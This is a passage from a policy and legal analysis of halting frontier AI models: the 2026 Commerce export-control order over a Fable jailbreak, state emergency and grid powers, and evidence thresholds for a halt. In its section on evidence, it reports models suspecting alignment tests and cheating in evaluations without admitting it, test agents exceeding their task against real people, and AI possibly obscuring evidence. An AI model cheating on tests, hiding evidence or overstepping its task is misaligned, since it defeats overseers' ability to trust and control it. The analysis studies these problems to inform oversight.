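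Anthropic later ran its own tests and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security experts signed an open letter against the shutdown, arguing that comparable abilities already existed elsewhere.

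Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and its tests address only part of the government's concern. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Officials could reasonably worry that whoever had found one small gap would find a larger one. But testers had already spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

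There is also little public evidence on how far ahead Mythos was. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that, in a British government test, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos did so in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The newer Mythos 5 may have been much better than the version tested.

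In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. But according to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but there is no published finding to that effect.

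On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. The government may have had secret evidence about China that would justify more, but if so, it should have shown that evidence to a judge or congressional committees.

### How the models came back

On June 18, four members of the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The signers included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

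Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because officials knew who would be using it.

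Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter cited three promises by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists:

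- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

The new classifier dealt with the jailbreak, but the promise about future models went well beyond that problem. Anthropic also offered to give government testers earlier access to some new models and to supply computing power for joint research. An official with the power to shut off a company's best product can get concessions that have little to do with the original problem.

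Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### Was the order legal?

The government never published the letter, so early legal commentary had to guess at its basis until Bloomberg printed the text on June 16. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written on June 15, observed that Commerce often sends "is informed" letters but had never sent one this broad. Rozenshtein, writing the same day, thought Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

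Lutnick based the order partly on a rule about exports that might help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could help those agencies, but says that using the rule to restrict every foreigner in the world has no precedent. An order limited to the countries in the rule would have been easier to defend, but it would have changed little because Anthropic already blocked access from China.

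Lutnick also cited the part of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with it. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for ordinary export licenses.

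The most serious problem is that letting someone use a model may not export anything. Export rules treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, but Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

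These objections are strong for ordinary customers but much weaker for employees who handle the weights. An order covering only the weights would probably have survived in court, but it would not have ended public access to Fable.

Lutnick lifted the order before any court had ruled on it. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated instead of suing. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it probably valued a quick settlement more than a legal victory months later. A customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit on June 23. Legion is an American company with developers in Canada, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded every law that could support it, and it invoked the major questions doctrine.

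Such challenges are difficult because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the decision was unreasonable. Congress should not copy that exemption in an AI halt law, because the two sides will most often dispute the facts.

### How much one case can show

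The June order shows that the government can take a leading AI model offline within about a day of an outside warning, without a new law. This weakens the argument that officials would be helpless unless Congress acts, at least when the company runs the model on its own servers and chooses to obey. The episode also shows that a halted model can return within weeks.

Nobody can tell whether the order prevented any harm, because attackers might never have used the jailbreak. The case is also weak evidence of how another company would fare, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and officials complained to Axios about its attitude as well as its model. The White House might have given a developer it was on better terms with a few days to fix the problem, and a developer with less to lose might have sued immediately.

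The case is an even weaker guide to stopping a training run. Officials had a finished model to test, a report from Amazon and a plausible link to foreign users, and they might have had none of these if the model had still been in training.

The order did affect other companies. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Officials have also backed the voluntary process in the president's June executive order with a threat, so it isn't entirely voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the process.

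### Was it a last resort?

Administration officials defended the export controls as a last resort, telling Politico that they had first spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying "our hands were tied."

This argument has some merit, because no federal law lets an official order a company to repair an AI model, so a government that believed the danger was urgent had few milder options. But according to Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes, and the new classifier was not ready until later in June. Nobody could have fixed the fault in that time, so in practice the company could only withdraw the models or have the government restrict them. Officials could also have made the order take effect a few days later, unless they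 had evidence that someone was already using the jailbreak in an attack.

Critics who disagree about the danger mostly agree that Congress should write standards for this power. Rozenshtein wants a legal framework with a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as Amodei had proposed days before the order, but wants a statute to set a fair and transparent process. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, believes the models' abilities are real but objects that there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no independent review.

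Several critics also want remedies that get stricter as the danger grows. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes four levels. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to wrongdoers, the developer would have to limit access and keep better records. If people could bypass the safeguards on a model's dangerous abilities, officials could restrict the model until the developer fixed those safeguards. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

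For credible and acute threats, Rasser proposes that a new agency review the evidence within 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency issued a written decision within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough to check a specific claim if the agency tested the model before release. That may be too slow for a model that is attacking other computers, so an agency would also need a way to act within hours and review the evidence afterward.

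Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that the staged return of Mythos proves that narrower options existed. This is convincing for Mythos, which had gone only to selected organizations from the start, so officials could have removed the ones they distrusted and left the rest connected. It is less convincing for Fable, which had hundreds of millions of unvetted potential users. The closest alternative on June 12 was probably to make Anthropic send all coding and security requests to an older model while it worked on a repair. That would have annoyed many customers, but they could have kept using Fable for everything else.

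Maldonado would also make officials show that foreign and freely downloadable models lack an ability before they restrict an American model that has it. This rule is sensible for cases like the Amazon jailbreak, because turning off one model achieves little if attackers can use another. But it should not apply when the danger is the model's own behavior. A model that is breaking into computers without human direction should not be left running just because a similar model exists elsewhere.

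## What US states could do through emergency and utility law

A frontier training run needs a large data center, which falls under the laws of the state it is in and usually buys power from a utility that the state regulates. If the federal government could not or would not halt a dangerous model, a governor or utility commission might try. No state has done so, so their powers can be judged only from the wording of laws written for hurricanes and blackouts. That wording is better evidence that a state lacks a power than that it has one, because a clear limit binds a governor, but a court would have to decide what a vague grant of power allows.

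### Governors' disaster powers

A declared emergency generally lets a governor issue orders with the force of law, suspend regulations and use private property. At least seven states name cyber incidents in their emergency laws (Greenberg, 2021, *Examples of States that Expressly Include/Define Cyber Incidents in Emergency Management*). None of the definitions mentions AI. North Carolina's may fit a misbehaving AI model best, because it covers a "technological failure or accident." North Dakota's would be the least useful for prevention, because it applies only after damage has occurred.

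Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, defines a disaster very broadly. Under the Code of Virginia's *Commonwealth of Virginia Emergency Services and Disaster Law of 2000*, disasters include cyber incidents, and a cyber incident includes an exploitable vulnerability, even if nobody has exploited it. The jailbreak behind the June order to Anthropic would arguably qualify, as would thousands of ordinary software bugs. But the governor must also judge the threat serious enough to warrant state disaster assistance to local governments and relief organizations. That test fits floods better than training runs, but a model attacking Virginia hospitals would probably meet it.

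The governor may then "control, restrict, allocate or regulate" the use and sale of food, fuel, clothing and other goods, services and resources. Computing is a service, so this power could cover a data center. But the wording reads like a power to ration, and a judge who followed the Supreme Court's reasoning on the eviction ban might limit it to that. Violating an order can be a Class 1 misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. The fine is too small to deter an AI company, although the manager of the data center might worry about jail.

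Virginia's time limit on emergency orders is unusually strict. An order lasts 45 days, and unless the legislature acts in that time, the governor may not issue a similar order for the same emergency. That rule would have stopped the repeat declarations that courts struck down in Michigan and Wisconsin.

The *Texas Disaster Act of 1975*, in the Texas Government Code, defines a disaster to include an "imminent threat" of widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause, and lists a "cybersecurity event" as an example. A governor could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but not on a test result suggesting that an unfinished model might help someone build a weapon next year, because that threat would not be imminent.

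The Texas governor may commandeer private property to cope with a disaster, but the state must pay for it. Only the legislature may close businesses in a disaster, so the governor might have to take over a data center to turn it off. Taking over 100,000 chips for 30 days, at $2 an hour for each chip, would cost the state $144 million. A disaster declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can keep renewing it. The legislature can end it, but normally meets only every other year.

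Texas law contains a power to cut computers off from the internet, but it covers only state agencies and others that get network security from the state's technology department. An AI company's lawyers would cite it as evidence that legislators had considered disconnection and chosen not to extend the power to private data centers.

California's governor has the broadest powers of the three. Under the *California Emergency Services Act*, an emergency requires conditions of disaster or "extreme peril" that are likely to be more than any one city or county can handle. *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism to the Act's examples. Harm caused by a model acting on its own might not count as cyberterrorism, but the examples follow the words "such as," so the list is open.

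California's *Government Code section 8627* lets the governor exercise "all police power vested in the state" during an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom relied on this section for his 2020 stay-at-home order, and a state appeals court rejected a nondelegation challenge to the Emergency Services Act, which contains it, the next year. The governor can also commandeer property or "personnel" if the state pays their reasonable value, and the personnel might include engineers who know how to shut down a model. California sets no fixed end date for an emergency, and its COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years.

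| State | Model already attacking computers | Worrying test of an unfinished model | Strongest power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Probably a disaster | Doubtful | Restricting services and resources | 45 days, with no repeat unless legislators act |
| Texas | Probably a disaster | Only if severe harm is imminent | Commandeering property, with payment | 30 days, renewable by the governor |
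| California | Probably an emergency | Only if it shows "extreme peril" | All of the state's police power | None fixed |

### When Texas can cut a data center's power

Utilities generally have a duty to serve any customer who pays and follows the rules. State commissions can attach conditions to a large new connection, but these usually concern cost and reliability. In November 2025, for example, Virginia's commission approved 14-year contracts for very large customers of the utility Dominion, so that households would not pay for equipment built for data centers that never opened.

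Texas went further in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which lets officials cut power to large customers in a grid emergency. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, can reduce their use in several ways:

- During firm load shed, the controlled blackouts that utilities impose when the grid runs short, they can cut power to customers that connected to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.
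- Around the time of an energy emergency alert, ERCOT can have a utility order a large customer to switch to its own generators or use less power. This applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, unless the commission sets a lower threshold, and only if their generators can meet at least half of their demand. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market.
- Customers of at least 75 megawatts can compete for payments to cut their use in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

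The state's utility commission can also require a data center that shares a site with an existing power plant to reduce its electricity use during certain events, but only if the requirement is necessary to keep the grid reliable.

All of these powers require a threat to the electricity supply, regardless of what the computers are doing. An official who used a mild shortage as a pretext for stopping a model would have trouble hiding it, because ERCOT publishes figures on supply and demand throughout the day. The data center would also have to get its electricity back once the grid recovered, whether or not the model was safe.

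A power cut might not interrupt the training run, because a company told to switch to its generators could keep training at least until the fuel ran out. If the cut did stop the run, it would also shut down everything else in the building, possibly including a hospital's records, and it would leave the saved copies of the model intact.

The best-known reductions by large computing sites in Texas have been voluntary. In August 2023, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms earned about $32 million in credits for using less power during a heat wave. Texas has also had forced cuts, which left more than four million homes and businesses without power during a winter storm in February 2021. Those cuts came before S.B. 6 and were unrelated to AI. Riot's case shows that a large computing site can reduce its power use quickly when it is paid to, but a company fighting a halt order would have an incentive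 to keep running.

The most useful part of S.B. 6 for an AI halt may be its requirement that utilities have a way to cut a new transmission customer's load, including any necessary technology, before the customer connects. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, this applies to all such customers except critical ones. Texas could amend the law to also allow the equipment to be used when, for example, a company defies a federal halt order. State officials would then not have to judge the AI model themselves. The amendment would also have to cover backup generators, or the company could turn them on.

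### Blocking new data centers

States and towns have been much more willing to block new data centers than to interfere with running ones. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain state environmental permits for data centers able to use at least 50 megawatts, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips draws well over that. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) calls this the first statewide moratorium and reports that 14 state legislatures have considered restrictions, but that towns and counties have enacted most of the limits so far.

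Hochul's order applies to new or expanded sites whose permit applications were still incomplete that day, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). The order has no fixed end date and lasts until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The condition for resuming permits is clear, but the administration that wants the pause also controls the pace of the study.

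The order could still affect a lot of construction. By May 2026, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a construction pause until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, though she conceded a moratorium would be appropriate, MultiState reports.

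Local voters have been less hesitant. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, voted 86 percent to 14 to ban data centers, stopping at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and sided against data centers in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them entirely. Illinois had seven measures, some of them only advisory.

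These votes are weak evidence of support for halting AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone who opposes a noisy data center nearby might still be happy to use a model trained in another state.

Blocking a new data center is also much easier legally than closing an existing one. A company usually has no right to a permit it has only applied for, but it has a much stronger claim to keep using a data center it built and opened under valid permits. Even the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would bar only construction and upgrades. Its summary contains no provision for turning off existing data centers, so companies could keep training larger models in them during the moratorium.

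### Incident reports without a power to halt

California and New York have passed laws that could help officials learn of a dangerous model but don't let them stop it. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). They have 15 days to report other serious incidents, the same deadline as in the federal AI Kill Switch Act.

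In California, routine AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is part of the governor's office and coordinates the response to earthquakes and fires. A governor could therefore receive a warning and act on it under disaster law, although legislators did not design the two to work together. The office would still need staff who could judge whether a report was serious.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

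In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and it would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop violations.

### Why one state might not be enough

A company can run copies of a finished model in several states at once, so closing a data center in Virginia might only slow the service. A training run is harder to move because the company would need tens of thousands of suitable chips at another site, although sending ten terabytes of saved training data there over a 10-gigabit connection would take only a little over two hours. The largest developers might have the chips, because they use several sites. California could have more leverage than Virginia or Texas because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the state can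 give orders to the people who control the machines.

An order like that would raise a problem under the Constitution's commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. Courts interpret the clause as also limiting what states can do on their own. A state may not favor its own businesses over those elsewhere, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. That ruling would help California defend limits on a model offered to Californians, but it would help less if the state ordered a San Francisco company to stop computers in Texas, especially if Texas wanted them to keep running.

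Federal law can also preempt, or override, state law. A December 2025 executive order sought to limit state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that preempting laws like California's and New York's would generally take an act of Congress. Even if federal law did not expressly ban state halts, a company could argue that a state order conflicted with a federal decision to let the model run. That argument would be stronger if the armed forces were using the model, because states may not obstruct federal operations.

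A federal halt law should therefore specify what states may do. Congress could let a governor order a data center in the state to stop operating for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless a federal official confirmed it. A governor who learned of a danger first could act on it, but no single state could keep a model from the rest of the country for long.

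## What evidence would justify a halt

An official with the power to halt a frontier AI model, such as a governor or cabinet secretary, would have to decide when the evidence justified using that power. A law can tie that decision to four kinds of trigger: the computing power used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, harm or loss of control that has already happened, and the speed of progress from one model to the next.

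| Trigger | What it measures | How early it fires | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used in training | Before or during training | A large but harmless model | A dangerous model that took little computing |
| Test results | What a model can do, or tries to do | Late in training or afterward | A model that succeeds only in simulations | An ability that the model hides or nobody tests |
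| Harm or loss of control | An event | After the model has acted | A minor fault that fits a broad definition | A first incident that is itself the disaster |
| Speed of progress | Change across several models | Possibly years before a disaster | A one-time jump | Steady progress to a dangerous level |

### Computing power and test results

Computing power gives early warning because a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before the run starts. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer it as a trigger because officials can count it and tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of. They would have experts regularly update the threshold, using broad tests of ability to see when newer models match older ones with less computing power. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update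 its threshold without asking the full Parliament.

A bigger weakness is that computing power is a very poor measure of whether a particular model is dangerous. A judge reviewing a halt order would want to know what was wrong with the model, and its size would not be a good reason to stop the company. Computing power is still a sensible way to decide which companies must report to the government and let it test their models.

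Test results are much more direct evidence, but they are becoming harder to trust. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, but an official who sees good behavior in such a test cannot easily tell whether it would continue in ordinary use. Perez cites the institute's July 2026 finding that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it.

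When a model suspects it is being tested, its good results become less reliable than its bad ones. An attack on its overseers is still worrying, although officials should check whether the model was treating the test as fiction. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because the model may act differently when it doesn't suspect a test. A halt law should therefore let officials rely on a bad test result, but should not treat a good one as proof that a model is safe.

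METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar weaknesses in a developer's own evidence. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not about their successors, which will be more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

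### Harm that has already happened

An incident is easier to prove than a prediction, and it can also point to a specific repair. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. By October 1 it had made the changes and could restart most testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A company ordered to shut down its main product would probably argue for much longer about what had gone wrong.

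Someone must also notice the incident. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

People seldom stop an AI system even when its harm is visible, according to Perez's study of reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately coded the remaining 1,400, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

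Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases, or about 80 percent. Among the other 241, companies and other private institutions withdrew the system in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 of the unstopped incidents. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority or nobody had built the technical means:

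| Type of incident | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harmful information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All types | 506 | 126 |

Of these 632 incidents, 35 involved systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, and the technical means were missing in 30 of those incidents. Frontier AI companies are increasingly building such systems.

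The 80 percent figure is not the share of harms that a halt law would have prevented. Perez did not count a system as stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was complete, so a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as unstopped even though no official could have intervened in time. The database also collects failures, so it probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm.

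The finding about missing legal authority is less secure. The two AI models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly hard ones, and changed the classification of five. Also, under one coding rule, deepfakes and similar content counted as legal gaps, which accounts for some of the large numbers in the table's middle column. A reader who thinks platforms cannot reliably detect such content would move many of those incidents to the technical column.

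The study is of limited use for frontier AI. Its database covers deployed systems, so it contains no evidence about halting a training run. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop: a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Perez's survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies helps explain why so few incidents lead to a stop. Seven have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly cut off a service or someone's right to use it.

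Many of these instruments also leave the regulated company to judge whether the trigger has occurred. Under the EU act, a business must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the business depends largely on the supplier for the information to judge this. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgment, one in Korea and one in Vietnam. Perez's survey excludes laws on existing activities such as driving, so it understates what officials can stop. In 2021, for example, California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars.

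### How fast models are improving

A speed trigger would fire when AI progress accelerated sharply, perhaps because AI systems had begun to do much of the research. It could warn officials before any dangerous model existed.

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on pretraining loss that could support such a trigger. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first main stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using this measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and described Pachocki's idea as a series of limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

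In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A trigger set at, for example, three times the old rate would have fired, but it is unclear whether it should have. The second trend covers only about nine months. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that two years of ordinary research at OpenAI produced results at about the same time, and that the company then used computing power it had not yet applied to pretraining. If so, the jump might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the jump is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure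 of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data.

Anthropic's progress has also accelerated, and the cause is similarly uncertain. The blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that scores for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain later.

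The evidence also depends on which measure is used. When Epoch AI, a research group, looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, one of its four measures showed none. Pretraining loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

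A limit on loss would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 models with published weights. At a constant loss, their scores on the same kind of index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies might also game the limit, since, as Ivanov notes, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be very capable.

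An outside agency might not see the relevant evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. An agency would need a legal right to the data and a duty to keep it secret.

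Another drawback of using speed as a reason for a halt is that it doesn't identify which model is dangerous. An acceleration would justify requiring more tests and more frequent reports, but officials should still need a test result or an incident to stop a particular model.

### How much proof the law could require

American law has several standards of proof. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they include:

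- **Reasonable suspicion:** specific facts that suggest wrongdoing, enough for the police to stop someone briefly
- **Probable cause:** a fair probability, enough for an arrest or a search
- **Substantial evidence:** enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, a test that courts often use to review agencies' findings
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** more likely than not, the usual standard in civil cases
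- **Clear and convincing evidence:** highly probable, the minimum for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will

The "adequate evidence" test for immediate nuclear orders, which the FRONTIER Act borrows, is close to probable cause.

A standard of proof means little until the law says what officials must prove. They might easily show that a model more likely than not poses a serious risk, but they could rarely show that it will more likely than not cause a disaster. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. It reasoned that a smaller chance of a greater harm could count as danger. Four years later, in a case about workplace benzene, a Supreme Court plurality said that regulators must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. It suggested that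 a one-in-a-billion chance of death would not be significant but that one in a thousand might be. An AI law could likewise specify how large the risk must be and, separately, how sure officials must be that the risk is that large.

Raising the standard of proof does not help if the evidence is unreliable. Anthropic's safety policy acknowledges that, once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the work behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to obscure evidence. The policy recommends "very high evidentiary standards." Perez objects that higher standards are a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence. An independent test on computers the model cannot reach would help more.

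Courts give agencies considerable deference on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its area of expertise at the frontiers of science. The Court also defers to the government on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted, without requiring detailed proof, officials' judgment that even training in peaceful activities could help terrorist groups.

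But deference has limits. In 1983 the Court also rejected the government's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, because officials had not adequately explained why they dropped the airbag requirement. An AI agency that relied entirely on a company's tests, or had few people who understood them, would have a weak claim to special expertise. Its claim would be much stronger if its own staff had reproduced the result.

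A company also has some right to see the evidence. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) involved a Chinese-owned American company that had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama, citing national security, ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated due process by not letting Ralls see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The court did not review the president's security judgment or give Ralls access to classified evidence.

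In an AI emergency, the government could probably disclose its evidence soon after issuing the order rather than before. But *Ralls* would not help a company much if the important evidence was secret, as officials' suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos may have been in June 2026. Congress could let company lawyers with security clearances see that evidence, as lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have done. The company's lawyers might be unable to discuss it with its engineers, who would be best able to spot a mistake, so a court might also need its own technical expert.

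### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A simple formula shows how likely the danger must be to justify a halt. Let C be the cost of halting a model that turns out to be safe, and L the loss that halting a dangerous model would avoid, after subtracting the cost of the halt. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then:

- halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C
- not halting has an expected cost of p × L

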